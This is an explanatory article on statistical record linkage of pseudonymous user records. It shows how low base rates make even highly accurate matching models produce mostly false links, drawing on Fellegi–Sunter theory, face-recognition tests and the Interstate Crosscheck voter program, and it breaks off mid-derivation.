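# Base rates in large-scale user linkage: why a 99% accurate model can produce mostly false matches

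## What linking users means and why pairwise accuracy misleads

Record linkage is the task of deciding which records belong to the same person or device when the records share no identifier. Statisticians began working on it in the 1940s, largely for administrative reasons. A census office needs it to avoid counting a student twice, once at home and once at university. Investigators of a civil war need it to count the dead when several organisations have kept separate lists of victims. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (Binette and Steorts, 2022), a review of the field, lists several other names for the task, including entity resolution and data matching.

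Linking users means working out which of the records people leave on networks belong to the same person. Phones change the addresses they broadcast, people write under more than one pseudonym, and a laptop's browser carries a different advertising identifier from the apps on its owner's phone. Someone who can link these records can follow a person from one to the next. Claims about this ability often rest on a single number, such as 99% accuracy at telling whether two records belong to the same person. In a large population, nearly all the links from a model that accurate can still be wrong. Almost every pair of records belongs to two different people, and there are so many of these pairs that even a small error rate can produce far more false links than there are true ones to find.

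### Counting the pairs

Suppose an app logs its users' activity in March and again in April, and gives everyone a new pseudonym in between. The same 10,000 people appear in both logs, with one record per person in each log. A linkage model takes one record from March and one from April and labels the pair "same" or "different". There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million pairs to label.

A pair is a *match* if its two records belong to one person, and a *non-match* otherwise. A *link* is a pair that the model labels "same", rightly or wrongly. Each March record has exactly one partner in April, so there are 10,000 matches and 99,990,000 non-matches. The *prevalence*, or base rate, is the share of compared pairs that are matches, which here is 1 in 10,000.

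Three rates describe how well the model does. *Recall* is the share of matches that it links. The *false positive rate* is the share of non-matches that it links. *Precision* is the share of its links that are matches. These are the usual definitions in record linkage; *Models of linkage error for capture-recapture estimation without clerical reviews* (2024), for example, gives the same ones. Recall depends only on how the model treats matches, and the false positive rate only on how it treats non-matches, so neither changes when the proportion of matches among the pairs changes. Precision does change, because the model's links can include both matches and non-matches.

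Counting shows how. Write p for prevalence, r for recall and f for the false positive rate, and let the model compare n pairs. Of these, pn are matches, and the model links rpn of them. The other (1 − p)n are non-matches, and the model links f(1 − p)n of those. Dividing the true links by all the links cancels n:

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

Now let the model be right on 99% of matches and on 99% of non-matches, so that r is 0.99 and f is 0.01. Run on the two logs, it gives these counts:

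| | Linked | Not linked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches | 9,900 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Non-matches | 999,900 | 98,990,100 | 99,990,000 |
| All pairs | 1,009,800 | 98,990,200 | 100,000,000 |

The model finds nearly all the true links, but it also produces 101 false links for each true one, so its precision is 9,900 / 1,009,800, or just under 1%. An analyst who searches for the April counterpart of one March pseudonym gets about a hundred candidates, probably including the right one.

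None of this would show up in a test with equal numbers of matches and non-matches, which researchers commonly run. On 10,000 of each, the same model makes 9,900 true links and 100 false ones, a precision of 99%. Precision is lower in the logs because prevalence there is 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 2 in the test.

*Pairwise accuracy*, the share of all tested pairs that a model labels correctly, is also misleading on the full set. The model above scores 99% there, but a rule that labels every pair "different" scores 99.99% without linking anyone, because it is wrong only on the 10,000 matches. *Probabilistic Blocking with An Application to the Syrian Conflict* (2018), on merging lists of war deaths, observes that in most practical settings the vast majority of pairs are non-matches left correctly unlinked. *Automatically matching topographical measurements of cartridge cases using a record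 linkage framework* (2020), on determining whether the same gun fired two cartridges, proposes precision and recall as the standard measures for the same reason.

Finding every match would raise precision in the example only from 0.98% to 0.99%, so a good model needs a much lower false positive rate. To reach 90% precision at the same recall, it can make at most 1,100 false links alongside the 9,900 true ones. That is 1,100 out of 99,990,000 non-matches, or about 1 in 90,900, some 900 times lower than the model's rate of 1 in 100. A balanced test would have trouble measuring a rate that low, because the model would average only about a tenth of an error on 10,000 non-matches.

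Some systems reach such rates and go well past them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tests face recognition by searching for a photograph in a *candidate pool*, the set of records among which a match is sought (called a *gallery* in biometrics). Its pool held mugshots of 12 million people. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2021) calculates the false positive rate per comparison for a system set to give one false alarm per 400 searches. The 331,201 searches for people outside the pool amount to almost 4 trillion comparisons, of which about 828, or roughly 1 in 5 billion, would be false positives. This is a first-order estimate, strictly valid only for algorithms that compare the photograph with each face in turn, and it rests on good, posed pictures. With photographs from ATM-style kiosks, error rates often exceeded 20% even for the more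 accurate algorithms. Still, the estimate shows that linkage can work in a population of millions. The false positive rate has to be compared with prevalence in each case.

### Tracking one person and discovering many

Linking users can mean either tracking or user discovery. *Tracking* means recognising one known target under a new identifier, as when a stalker who saw a phone's address yesterday tries to find the same phone among today's addresses. *User discovery* means finding all the identifiers in a large set that share a user, with no target chosen beforehand.

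Tracking one target in a pool of N identifiers that includes the target requires N comparisons, one of which is a match, so prevalence is 1/N. Discovery across two logs of N people requires N² comparisons and has N matches, so prevalence is again 1/N. (Within a single log the result is nearly the same. If every user holds two of the N identifiers, there are N/2 matches among N(N − 1)/2 pairs, a prevalence of 1/(N − 1).) Because prevalence is equal, precision is too, and about 1% of the 99% model's links are correct whether the task is to find one person or all 10,000.

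However, tracking one target yields about 100 false links, while discovery yields 999,900, or N times as many. A detective can check a hundred candidates in a morning, ruling out those who were abroad at the time or are the wrong age, but checking a million by hand is impractical. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of records. Binette and Steorts treat this mainly as a computing problem, which it is, but the number of false links grows at the same rate.

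Tracking also has the advantage that N is the size of the candidate pool, which may be far smaller than the population, so a model that is useless across a city may be usable in an office. An observer who knows that the target is one of 50 people in a building makes 50 comparisons. On average, the 99% model then produces 0.99 true links and 0.49 false ones, for a precision of 67%.

A larger pool is also more likely to contain a wrong candidate who closely resembles the right one, which makes the right one harder to rank first. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) gathers the evidence on faces. In one set of tests, with pools of 1,000 to 64,000 people, the rate at which the right person ranked first fell roughly in line with the logarithm of the pool's size. This decline is slow, which is one reason ranking candidates can work where labelling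 every pair fails.

### When the target may be absent

So far, everyone in the March log has also appeared in the April log. This rarely happens in real logs, because people delete the app, buy another phone or stay at home. Researchers call a test *closed-set* if every query has a true match in the pool and *open-set* if some queries have none. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) notes that most academic research on face identification uses closed-set tests, while real deployments are open-set.

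When some March users are absent in April, the number of matches falls but the number of non-matches barely changes. Suppose only 1,000 of the 10,000 March users are still there in April, and newcomers fill the other places. Prevalence drops to 1 in 100,000, and the 99% model now makes 990 true links and 999,990 false ones, a precision of 0.1%. The stricter model, with a false positive rate of 1 in 90,900, reached 90% precision when everyone was present. Its recall and false positive rate are unchanged, but it now makes 990 true links and the same 1,100 false ones, so its precision falls to 47%.

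Simulations show that, on top of this arithmetic, scarce matches can make the error rates themselves worse. *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage* (2016) tested Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter's classic statistical linkage method on 100 pairs of artificial files for each scenario. The method did well when the files had many people in common, but its precision fell as the overlap shrank. The version tested learns what a match looks like from the files it is linking, and when matches were scarce, it picked out the wrong group of pairs as matches.

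If the person being searched for is not in the gallery, every candidate returned is a false match. Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, identify wrongful arrest as the worst outcome. They propose running ten separately trained face matchers and accepting a result only if all ten rank the same person first. With good photographs and a gallery of about 12,900 people, all ten agreed for 99.9% of the people who were in the gallery. They also agreed for 5.7% of the people who were not in it, and every one of those matches was necessarily wrong.

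The accuracy reported for that setting, 97.1%, is the plain average of the success rates on present and absent people, so it corresponds to a test in which half of all searches have a match. If only one search in a hundred were for a person in the gallery, a hundred searches would yield one correct name and between five and six wrong ones, a precision of about 15%. The base rate in an open-set search therefore depends on both the size of the gallery and the chance that the target is in it.

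### Interstate Crosscheck

The Interstate Crosscheck Program has already tested this arithmetic on a national scale, without machine learning. Americans who move to another state often leave their old voter registration behind, and the program let states compare their rolls to find these duplicates and, occasionally, people who had voted twice. According to MIT Election Lab's *Interstate voter registration data matching*, it began in 2005 with Kansas, Iowa, Missouri and Nebraska and grew to nearly 30 states. It stopped in 2019 after a lawsuit over its data security and has been inactive since.

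Goel, Meredith and colleagues (2020) examined how reliable Crosscheck's links were in *One Person, One Vote*. Crosscheck gave each state a list of registrations that matched one in another state on first name, last name and date of birth. In 2012 it processed more than 45 million records and flagged more than a million. The researchers asked every participating state for its list, but only Iowa could supply one that showed whether the last four digits of the two social security numbers matched. Two different people with the same name and birth date share those digits only once in 10,000 cases, so the digits are a good check on whether two registrations belong to the same person.

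Iowa's 2012 list held 100,140 pairs, and both sets of digits were on file for 34,900 of them. Goel and colleagues found that the digits agreed in 25,987 of these pairs and differed in 8,913. The rule therefore had a precision of about 74% for finding people registered twice, at least among pairs with known digits. But in the 1,483 pairs where both registrations had a vote recorded in 2012, the digits agreed in only seven. For finding double voters, the same rule on the same list was wrong 99.5% of the time. Moving house is common and voting twice is very rare, so true matches made up most of the first group and very little of the second.

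Public debate conflated the two figures. Pettigrew and Komisarchik (2017), in *Pence's voter fraud commission will almost certainly 'find' thousands of duplicate registrations*, wrote that at least 199 of every 200 registrations flagged by Crosscheck's method were false matches. The ACLU of Kansas, a civil-liberties group that sued over the programme, cited studies showing false positives more than 99% of the time. Iowa's counts support these claims only for pairs in which both registrations show a vote. A precision figure means little unless readers know which pairs it covers, and critics of a linkage system can overlook this as easily as its promoters can.

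Two particular people are unlikely to share a name and a full date of birth, but many pairs of strangers do. Common names bring together large groups, and the number of pairs in a group grows much faster than the group. Pettigrew and Komisarchik counted 12,553 registered voters called Maria Rodriguez. Even a group of 200 voters with the same first and last name, all born in the same year, contains 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 pairs. If birthdays fell evenly over the year, each pair would share one with probability 1/365, so about 55 pairs would do so by chance.

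Birthdays are unevenly distributed, which makes coincidences more frequent. More births happen on weekdays and in autumn. Women called June tend to have been born in June, and many women called Josefina were born on March 19, the associated name day. Names also go in and out of fashion, so people with the same name were often born in the same years. Goel and colleagues account for all this when they estimate the number of coincidences. For n vote records with the same name and birth year, they expect n(n − 1)/2 × Σq² pairs to share a birthday by chance, where q is the probability of each date for people with that first name and birth year. They subtract this from the number of pairs observed, make a small correction, and add up the results over all names and years. An older method that largely ignored the fashions in names gave about 200,000 double votes on their data, roughly ten times their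 estimate.

That data covered 104 million votes cast in 2012, and 763,133 pairs of votes matched on name and birth date. The researchers estimate that in about 21,700 of those pairs, both votes were recorded for the same person. The other 741,000 or so, 97% of the total, belonged to different people who happened to share a name and birth date. Many of the people with two recorded votes may have voted only once, because a clerk can mistakenly record a vote against someone's old registration. A clerical error rate of 1.3% would explain nearly all of these cases, but this makes no difference for linkage, since both records still belong to the same person.

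The 104 million records form about 5.4 quadrillion pairs, so the rule's 741,000 coincidental matches amount to a false positive rate of roughly 1 in 7 billion. A test on a few thousand pairs would almost certainly have found no false positives. Yet precision was only about 3%, because just one pair in 250 billion was a true match.

One more field would have been enough to reverse that result. If the last four digits of every voter's social security number were on file and free of typing errors, requiring them to agree would cut the coincidental matches by a factor of 10,000 (in linkage theory, agreement on them has a likelihood ratio of about 10,000). About 74 false links would remain alongside the 21,700 true ones, and precision would exceed 99%. In practice, at least one of the two numbers was missing for 65% of the pairs on Iowa's list, and the officials who had to act on those pairs could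 not tell whether they were true or false links.

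## The Fellegi–Sunter theory of record linkage

If two records share the last four digits of a social security number, they very probably belong to one person. Agreement on sex is much weaker evidence, and a disagreement on surname may only be a typing error. Record linkage requires a way to weigh such evidence and add it up. In 1959, Newcombe, Kennedy and colleagues described a method that a computer could run, in *Automatic Linkage of Vital Records*. They wanted to follow Canadian families through public records to study hereditary disease. Their first task was to link 34,138 births in British Columbia in 1955 to the parents' marriages, using records of the 114,471 marriages that took place there between 1946 and 1955.

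For each item on the two records, they worked out how often it agreed in correctly matched pairs and how often it agreed in pairs formed by chance. The score for an agreement was the logarithm of the first frequency minus the logarithm of the second. Disagreements also had scores, usually negative. If both records showed that the husband and wife came from British Columbia, the score was small, because many local couples did. If both showed that he came from Switzerland and she from New Zealand, the score was large. The computer added up the scores and linked the pair if the total was above zero.

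Checks on about a fifth of the files suggested that this method found 98.3% of the matches and that 0.7% of its links were false. A cut-off of zero accepts evidence that barely favours a match, which is safe only where matches are common. Matches were common here because the computer compared two records only if the husband's surname sounded alike on both, and so did the wife's. In the part of the files checked most closely, 2,174 of 3,406 such pairs were matches. The computer made four false links there when it used the couple's ages, and 26 when it did not. Newcombe and colleagues expected the share of false links to grow in proportion to the number of marriages searched, and recommended using more identifying details for larger populations.

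Ten years later, Fellegi and Sunter, statisticians at Canada's Dominion Bureau of Statistics, gave probabilistic record linkage a mathematical basis. Most later work in the field builds on their model.

### Comparison vectors and weights

In *A Theory for Record Linkage*, Fellegi and Sunter first reduce each pair of records to a list of codes, such as "surname agrees", "first name missing on one record" or "city agrees but street differs". The decision whether to link the pair depends only on this list, called the *comparison vector*, γ.

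The *m-probability* of a comparison vector γ, written m(γ), is the probability that a match produces it, and the *u-probability*, u(γ), is the probability that a non-match does. The likelihood ratio, m(γ)/u(γ), is how many times more probable γ is for a match than for a non-match. Its logarithm is the pair's *weight*.

Ten yes-or-no fields give 1,024 comparison vectors, too many to estimate the probability of each separately. Fellegi and Sunter therefore assume *conditional independence*, which means that among matches, an error in one field does not make an error in another more likely, and the same holds for accidental agreements among non-matches. One can then multiply the ratios for the separate fields, or add their logarithms, as in Newcombe's scores.

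Take the March and April logs of the previous section, with 10,000 users each. Suppose each record has four fields: a software fingerprint (the combination of device model, browser version and settings), a network prefix (the leading part of the internet address), a language setting and a set of habitual sites. These invented probabilities describe them:

| Field | Agrees for a match (m) | Agrees for a non-match (u) | Ratio if it agrees | Ratio if it disagrees |
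|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software fingerprint | 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 | 0.053 |
| Network prefix | 0.6 | 0.001 | 600 | 0.40 |
| Language | 0.98 | 0.2 | 4.9 | 0.025 |
| Habitual sites | 0.7 | 0.002 | 350 | 0.30 |

The ratio for a disagreement is (1 − m)/(1 − u). The network prefix is the least stable field because people change networks. Agreement on it is still the best evidence of a match, since strangers rarely share one. Language is stable but widely shared, so agreement on it is weak evidence, while a disagreement divides the odds of a match by 40. When all four fields agree, the likelihood ratio is 19 × 600 × 4.9 × 350, or about 19.6 million.

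### The three decisions and the theorem

Fellegi and Sunter allow three decisions about a pair: link, non-link, or *possible link*, which leaves the pair for a person to examine. Two error levels constrain the decision rule: μ, the probability of linking a non-match (the false positive rate), and λ, the probability of declaring a match a non-link. The best rule at given error levels leaves the fewest pairs undecided.

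Their theorem shows how to build it. List all the comparison vectors in decreasing order of m(γ)/u(γ). Start at the top and declare links, adding up u(γ) until the total reaches μ. Then start at the bottom and declare non-links, adding up m(γ) until the total reaches λ. The vectors in between are the possible links. (If a vector would overshoot the total, the rule decides at random for a fraction of its pairs. The error levels must also be low enough that the two ends do not overlap.)

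A rule with error level λ rejects a fixed share of the matches and either links the rest or leaves them undecided, so leaving few matches undecided means linking as many as possible. Linking a vector γ adds m(γ) to the share of matches linked and u(γ) to the share of non-matches falsely linked, which is also limited. The rule should therefore link the vectors with the highest m(γ)/u(γ). If it links a vector with a low ratio while leaving one with a higher ratio undecided, it can exchange some of the first for some of the second and link more matches with the same share of false links. The roles are reversed at the bottom of the list, where rejecting a vector adds m(γ) to the share of matches wrongly rejected and u(γ) to the share of non-matches correctly rejected. Fellegi and Sunter point out that this is the likelihood ratio test from the classical theory of hypothesis testing.

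In the four-field example, all the vectors with three or four agreements have ratios above 13,000, those with two have ratios between 11 and 277, and those with one or none have ratios below 0.24. Suppose the rule links pairs with at least three agreements, rejects those with at most one, and leaves those with exactly two undecided. Its false positive rate is then about 1 in 33,000, and its λ is 0.9%. It links 84.8% of matches and leaves 14.3% of them undecided, along with 1.07% of non-matches. No other rule based on these four fields leaves fewer pairs undecided at the same error levels.

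### What the theorem leaves out

Fellegi and Sunter note in their appendix that the proportions of matches and non-matches appear in neither the theorem nor its proof. This is because both error levels are conditional on a pair's true status, with μ measured as a share of the non-matches and λ as a share of the matches. An analyst can therefore find the optimal rule for chosen error levels without knowing how rare matches are.

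The share of links that are false depends on prevalence. With 10,000 people in each log, the rule above makes about 8,480 true links and 3,040 false ones, a precision of 74%. With a million people in each log and the same m and u, it makes about 848,000 true links and 30.4 million false ones, a precision of 2.7%. The rule's error levels are the same in both cases, and it is still optimal in the sense of the theorem.

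The undecided pairs are also mostly non-matches. In the smaller logs, the rule leaves 1.07% of non-matches undecided, which is more than a million pairs, and a clerk would have to separate them from about 1,430 matches. Fellegi and Sunter wanted to minimise the undecided group because manual work is expensive, and wrote that a linkage process is "of doubtful utility" if the group is large. They also noted that in most practical cases matches are a very small share of all pairs, so non-matches make up most of the workload.

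Prevalence enters through Bayes' rule. If p is the prevalence, then among pairs with comparison vector γ, matches and non-matches occur in the proportion p × m(γ) to (1 − p) × u(γ). In terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are p/(1 − p), the odds that a pair is a match before considering the evidence. The posterior odds are the odds of a match after considering the evidence.

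The 99% model from the previous section fits this form if we treat its label as the only field. It labels 99% of matches and 1% of non-matches "same", so that label has a likelihood ratio of 99. The prior odds in the logs are 1 to 9,999. Multiplying gives posterior odds of 99 to 9,999, or 1 to 101, the same ratio of true to false links that we found by counting. A link with a 90% chance of being correct has posterior odds of 9 to 1, which requires a likelihood ratio of about 90,000.

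Four fields can supply that, at least for some pairs:

| Fields that agree | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a match, prior odds 1 to 9,999 | Probability of a match, prior odds 1 to 999,999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 19,551,000 | 99.95% | 95% |
| All but language | 99,750 | 91% | 9% |
| All but software | 54,158 | 84% | 5% |
| All but habitual sites | 16,792 | 63% | 1.7% |
| All but network prefix | 13,047 | 57% | 1.3% |
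| Software and language only | 11 | 0.1% | 0.001% |

Among 10,000 people, a pair that agrees on all four fields is almost certainly a match, and among a million the odds in favor of a match are still about 20 to 1. But only 39% of matches agree on all four. If only the prefix differs, as it might when a person changes networks, the probability of a match is 57% among 10,000 people and 1.3% among a million.

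Logarithms make the effect of population size easier to see. In base 2, agreement on all four fields adds 24.2 bits to the log odds of a match. Prior odds of 1 to 9,999 subtract 13.3 bits, and prior odds of 1 to 999,999 subtract 19.9. Every tenfold increase in the population subtracts another 3.3 bits, which can be offset by agreement on one more independent field with a likelihood ratio of 10.

For a fixed prevalence, ordering pairs by posterior probability is the same as ordering them by likelihood ratio, so the theorem's ranking still holds. Prevalence does affect the threshold for linking. Binette and Steorts describe a 1968 proposal by the statistician Benjamin Tepping to assign a loss to each kind of mistake and choose the decision with the lowest expected loss. If the only decisions are to link or not to link, and a false link is nine times as bad as a missed match, linking a pair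 is the better choice when the probability of a match exceeds 90%. In the example, this requires a likelihood ratio of about 90,000 among 10,000 people, and two of the comparison vectors qualify. Among a million people, it requires a ratio of about 9 million, and only full agreement qualifies.

### Estimating m, u and prevalence without labels

Applying the theory requires values for m, u and p. The direct way to estimate them is to draw a sample of pairs, establish which are matches and count. Fellegi and Sunter mentioned this method, which also came from Tepping, but doubted that it was easy to carry out. One obstacle is that matches are rare. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, a random sample of 10,000 pairs contains one match on average.

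Fellegi and Sunter offered two methods for estimating the m and u probabilities. The first uses known frequencies and error rates. If a share f of the population has a certain surname, two records of the same person agree on that name with probability close to f, and records of two different people agree on it with probability f². The likelihood ratio is then roughly 1/f, somewhat lower if the records contain errors, so agreement on a rare name counts for more. The second method uses only the files being linked. With three conditionally independent fields, the observed rates at which fields agree, separately and together, give seven equations in seven unknowns, which are an m and a u for each field and the number of matches.

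The four-field example shows why the second method can work. Among non-matches, the network prefix and the habitual sites both agree with probability 0.001 × 0.002, which gives about 200 pairs in the logs of 10,000 people. Among the 10,000 matches, both agree for 42%, or 4,200 pairs. Coincidence therefore explains only about 200 of the roughly 4,400 pairs that agree on both fields, and the rest must come from matches.

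The usual method today extends this idea. It treats the pairs as a mixture of two groups, so that the overall probability of a comparison vector is

P(γ) = p × m(γ) + (1 − p) × u(γ)

and looks for the values of p, m and u that make the observed vectors most probable. William Winkler in 1988 and Matthew Jaro in 1989 independently proposed finding them with the *expectation-maximisation* (EM) algorithm, which alternates between two steps. Murray (2016), in *Probabilistic Record Linkage and Deduplication after Indexing, Blocking, and Filtering*, sets them out. The algorithm starts from a guess at p, m and u. In the first step, it computes for each comparison vector the probability that a pair with that vector is a match:

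s(γ) = p × m(γ) / (p × m(γ) + (1 − p) × u(γ))

In the second step, it counts each pair as s of a match and 1 − s of a non-match, and recalculates the parameters from these fractional counts. The new p is the average of s over all pairs, and the new m for a field is the share of the fractional matches in which the field agrees. The two steps repeat until the estimates barely change.

The algorithm has no labels showing which group consists of matches. Farley and Gutman (2020) point out in *A Bayesian Approach to Linking Data Without Unique Identifiers* that the mixture model finds two groups even if the files have nobody in common. Winkler concluded from experience at the US Census Bureau that the method works well under four conditions: matches make up more than 5% of the pairs, the two groups are well separated, typing errors are few, and there are enough fields that some can make up for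 errors in others. A prevalence of 1 in 10,000 is one five-hundredth of that 5% threshold.

The 5% figure is a rule of thumb, and the method sometimes works at much lower prevalences. Murray tried EM on 10,000 artificial records with German names and birth dates, 1,000 of which were corrupted copies of others. Among the 371,944 pairs with the same initials, the prevalence was 0.27%, and EM estimated 0.29%. Its estimates of the error rates were less reliable, but they improved when Murray first discarded pairs that agreed on fewer than two of the five fields, which raised the prevalence to 2.9%.

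Mauricio Sadinle's simulations in *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage* show that the Fellegi–Sunter mixture model loses precision as the two files have fewer people in common. Each artificial file held 500 records with a given name, family name, age group and occupation, and each record had errors in one to three of these fields. The files had 500, 250 or 50 people in common, so the prevalence of matches among all record pairs was 1 in 500, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 5,000. The model performed well at 1 in 500, but when the overlap was small, it split off the pairs that disagreed on nearly every field and treated the rest as matches.

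In the hardest case, with 50 people in common, Sadinle also set the model's nominal false positive rate to 0.0025 and let it leave pairs undecided. Precision stayed very low, partly because the estimated error rates were unreliable and partly because the target was far too lenient. With 249,950 non-matches, a rate of 0.25% allows about 625 false matches, more than twelve times the number of true matches.

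A second model in the same simulations performed much better. It estimated the number of people appearing in both files along with its other parameters, and used that number when deciding on each link. Sadinle also tried a version that treated every possible set of links as equally probable beforehand, and it did barely better than the older method. All three methods allowed each record at most one partner, so the treatment of prevalence could explain the improvement but this restriction could not. With 500 records in each file and 50 links in place, a single candidate must have a likelihood ratio of about 4,000 to be as probable as "no partner" under the second model. With 250 links in place, the required ratio is about 250. Under the version with equal probabilities, it is always 1.

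### When the fields are not independent

Conditional independence rarely holds exactly. People who live together share an internet connection, usually a language and often some favourite sites. Colleagues whose company issues everyone the same phone have similar software fingerprints and share the office network. For such pairs, agreement on one field makes agreement on the others more likely, so multiplying the separate ratios counts much of the same evidence twice.

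Suppose everyone in the two logs lives with one other user. Then 10,000 pairs combine one housemate's March record with the other's April record. Suppose also that in these pairs the network prefix and the language agree as often as they do for one person's own records, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.98, while the software agrees with probability 0.3 and the habitual sites with probability 0.1. All four fields then agree with probability 0.6 × 0.98 × 0.3 × 0.1, or 1.8%, which is about 176 pairs. If the fields agreed independently across all 99.99 million non-matches, only two would agree on all four.

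The true likelihood ratio for full agreement is now about 220,000, some 90 times lower than the 19.6 million that multiplication gives. Among links with full agreement, 4.4% are false, compared with the 0.05% that the formula predicts. The result is still usable, but the stated confidence is far too high. The errors also involve people who live together, which may matter a great deal to an investigator trying to tell a suspect from a flatmate.

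In this example, housemates account for a smaller share of false links as the population grows, because each person still has only one housemate while the number of strangers rises. In logs of a million people, about 17,600 pairs of housemates and 20,000 pairs of strangers agree on all four fields, so there are roughly twice as many false links as independence predicts.

Dependence can also distort the estimates, especially when the fields are weak. In the smaller logs, about a million non-matches agree on both software and language, compared with only 9,310 matches. If non-matches agreed on both fields 1% more often than independence predicts, there would be about 10,000 extra agreeing pairs, which is more than all the matches contribute. EM cannot distinguish these extra pairs from matches using these fields alone.

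Fellegi and Sunter warned that when agreement on one field depends on agreement on another, the weights can no longer be read as probabilities. They still believed that linkage would be "quite robust" if the files held enough identifying information. Later evidence supports both points, which are compatible because errors in the weights can distort the probabilities without changing how pairs are ranked. In Murray's test, agreement on first name and agreement on last name were clearly dependent among the true matches, which helps explain why the estimated error rates were off. Binette and Steorts report a 2019 comparison in which a model that allowed for dependence linked more accurately when the fields were weak, but made little difference when they were strong.

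Using a single u for each field also hides differences between people. In the example, strangers share a network prefix with probability 0.001 on average, but a large mobile operator might route 3% of all users through one prefix. Agreement on that prefix has a ratio of only 20, compared with 600 on average. For users on that prefix, a pair that agrees on all four fields has a 98.5% probability of being a match among 10,000 people, but only 39% among a million.

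Stringham (2021), in *Fast Bayesian Record Linkage With Record-Specific Disagreement Parameters*, dealt with this by estimating separate u-probabilities for each record in the smaller file. The study looked for Union Army veterans in the 1900 US census, where a John Smith shares his name with many more people than most veterans do. The method found over 50% more true matches than a model with one set of u-probabilities, at the same accuracy, when both were judged against links that experts had made by hand.

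### Using a learned score

The comparison vector can record degrees of similarity instead of just agreement or disagreement. McVeigh, Spahn and Murray (2020), in *Scaling Bayesian Probabilistic Record Linkage with Post-Hoc Blocking*, linked California voter lists from 1932 and 1936, which software had transcribed from scanned pages with many errors. In one record, "Adams" had become "Dams". A strict comparison counts this as a disagreement, but a measure of string similarity gives it 0.85 out of 1. The researchers grouped these similarity scores into a few levels, each with its own m and u.

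A neural network that takes two whole records and returns one similarity score can replace the comparison vector in the same way. The score needs no calibration for ranking pairs. Fellegi and Sunter observed that any increasing function of m/u works as well as the ratio, so a score that puts pairs in the same order leads to the same decisions. If the order differs, the rule loses some power but can still be useful.

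Turning the score into a probability requires measuring how often each range of scores occurs among known matches and among known non-matches. The ratio of these two frequencies is the likelihood ratio. Many networks return a score between 0 and 1, which is at best the probability of a match for the mixture of pairs in the training data. If it is, and half of those pairs were matches, a score of q corresponds to a likelihood ratio of q/(1 − q). Multiplying this ratio by the prior odds of the real task gives the odds of a match.

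At prior odds of 1 to 9,999, a score of 0.999 then means a 9% chance of a match, 0.9999 means 50%, and 0.999999 means 99%. These scores are nearly identical on a scale from 0 to 1, and training may penalize a network very little for confusing them, but the differences determine whether a link is reliable.

Checking them takes a very large number of non-matches. If a test on 10,000 independent non-matches produces no false links, the false positive rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 (the upper end of a 95% confidence range). With a recall of 99%, the test therefore shows only that the likelihood ratio is at least about 3,300, which means at least a 25% chance that a link found in the logs of 10,000 people is a match. Non-matches are easy to produce. Two known records each for 2,000 people yield almost 4 million of them, though these are not independent, because every record appears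 in thousands of pairs. The non-matches also have to include housemates and colleagues in realistic numbers, because these are the pairs the model is most likely to link by mistake.

The measured frequencies also go out of date. Fellegi and Sunter allowed analysts to reuse weights from an earlier linkage only if the populations are comparable and the process that creates the records has not changed. Suppose a browser update between March and April alters everyone's software fingerprint. Almost no match now agrees on that field, but the old weights still count the disagreement as evidence of 19 to 1 against a match. A pair that agrees on the other three fields therefore keeps its old ratio of 54,158, which gives an estimated 84% chance of a match. But the update makes matches and non-matches alike disagree on the field, so the disagreement is no longer evidence. The correct figure is now about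 99%.

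## How thresholds, ranking, filtering and clustering change the result

In the two logs of 10,000 people, the 99% model made 101 false links for every true one. But most linkage models return a score, so an analyst can require a higher score before linking a pair. How much this helps depends on how high the wrongly linked pairs score, which can vary widely between models with the same 99% accuracy.

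Raising the threshold can have very different effects on two models that are both 99% accurate. In one, the 1% of non-matches that the model gets wrong have the same scores as true matches, so a higher threshold removes true and false links in equal proportion, and precision stays at about 1%. In the other, these non-matches score barely above the threshold while nearly all matches score far above it, so a slightly higher threshold removes the false links and keeps nearly all the true ones.

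### Raising the threshold

Bell-shaped score distributions lie between these extremes. In this invented example, the scores of non-matches follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of matches follow one with mean 4.65 and the same standard deviation. A threshold at the midpoint, 2.325, misclassifies 1% of each group, so the model is 99% accurate. The figures that follow are calculated from these distributions, not measured on a real system.

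Write Φ(x) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. A threshold t then gives

false positive rate = 1 − Φ(t)

recall = Φ(4.65 − t)

A search for one March user among 10,000 April records compares that user with one match and 9,999 non-matches. At a threshold of 4.35, the false positive rate is 0.0000068, or 1 in 147,000, and recall is Φ(0.30), or 62%. The average search returns 0.618 true links and 9,999 × 0.0000068 = 0.068 false ones, so precision is 0.618 / 0.686, or 90%.

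| Threshold | Recall | False links per search, 10,000 candidates | Precision | False links per search, 1 million candidates | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.325 | 99% | 100 | 1% | 10,000 | 0.01% |
| 3.5 | 87% | 2.3 | 27% | 233 | 0.4% |
| 4.0 | 74% | 0.32 | 70% | 32 | 2.3% |
| 4.35 | 62% | 0.068 | 90% | 6.8 | 8% |
| 5.47 | 21% | 0.0002 | 99.9% | 0.02 | 90% |

A model that looks useless at the midpoint threshold can, at a stricter one, find 60% of the matches among 10,000 people, with 90% of its links correct. Among a million people, the model misses 80% of the matches at the same precision.

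The 90% precision is an average over all links, and the weakest links are much less reliable. In this model the likelihood ratio at score x is e^(4.65(x − 2.325)), which is about 12,300 at the threshold of 4.35. With prior odds of 1 to 9,999, a pair exactly at the threshold has a 55% chance of being a match. Making every link at least 90% likely to be a match requires raising the threshold to 4.78, which lowers recall to 45%.

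A single threshold may also be wrong when some records contain more information than others. A record with only a name has no other fields that could differ, so it scores well against records of many other people with the same name. In *Entity Resolution in Practice*, Pavani, Aluri and colleagues (2026) therefore required higher scores for pairs with fewer filled-in fields in common. On a set of 194,000 music records, this raised cluster purity, a measure of how little the final groups mix different entities, from 77.7% to 86.1%.

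### Taking the best candidate

Someone tracking a single target can do without a threshold and take the candidate with the highest score. If the true match scores x, a given non-match scores lower with probability Φ(x), and all N − 1 of them do with probability Φ(x)^(N−1). Averaging over the possible scores of the match gives

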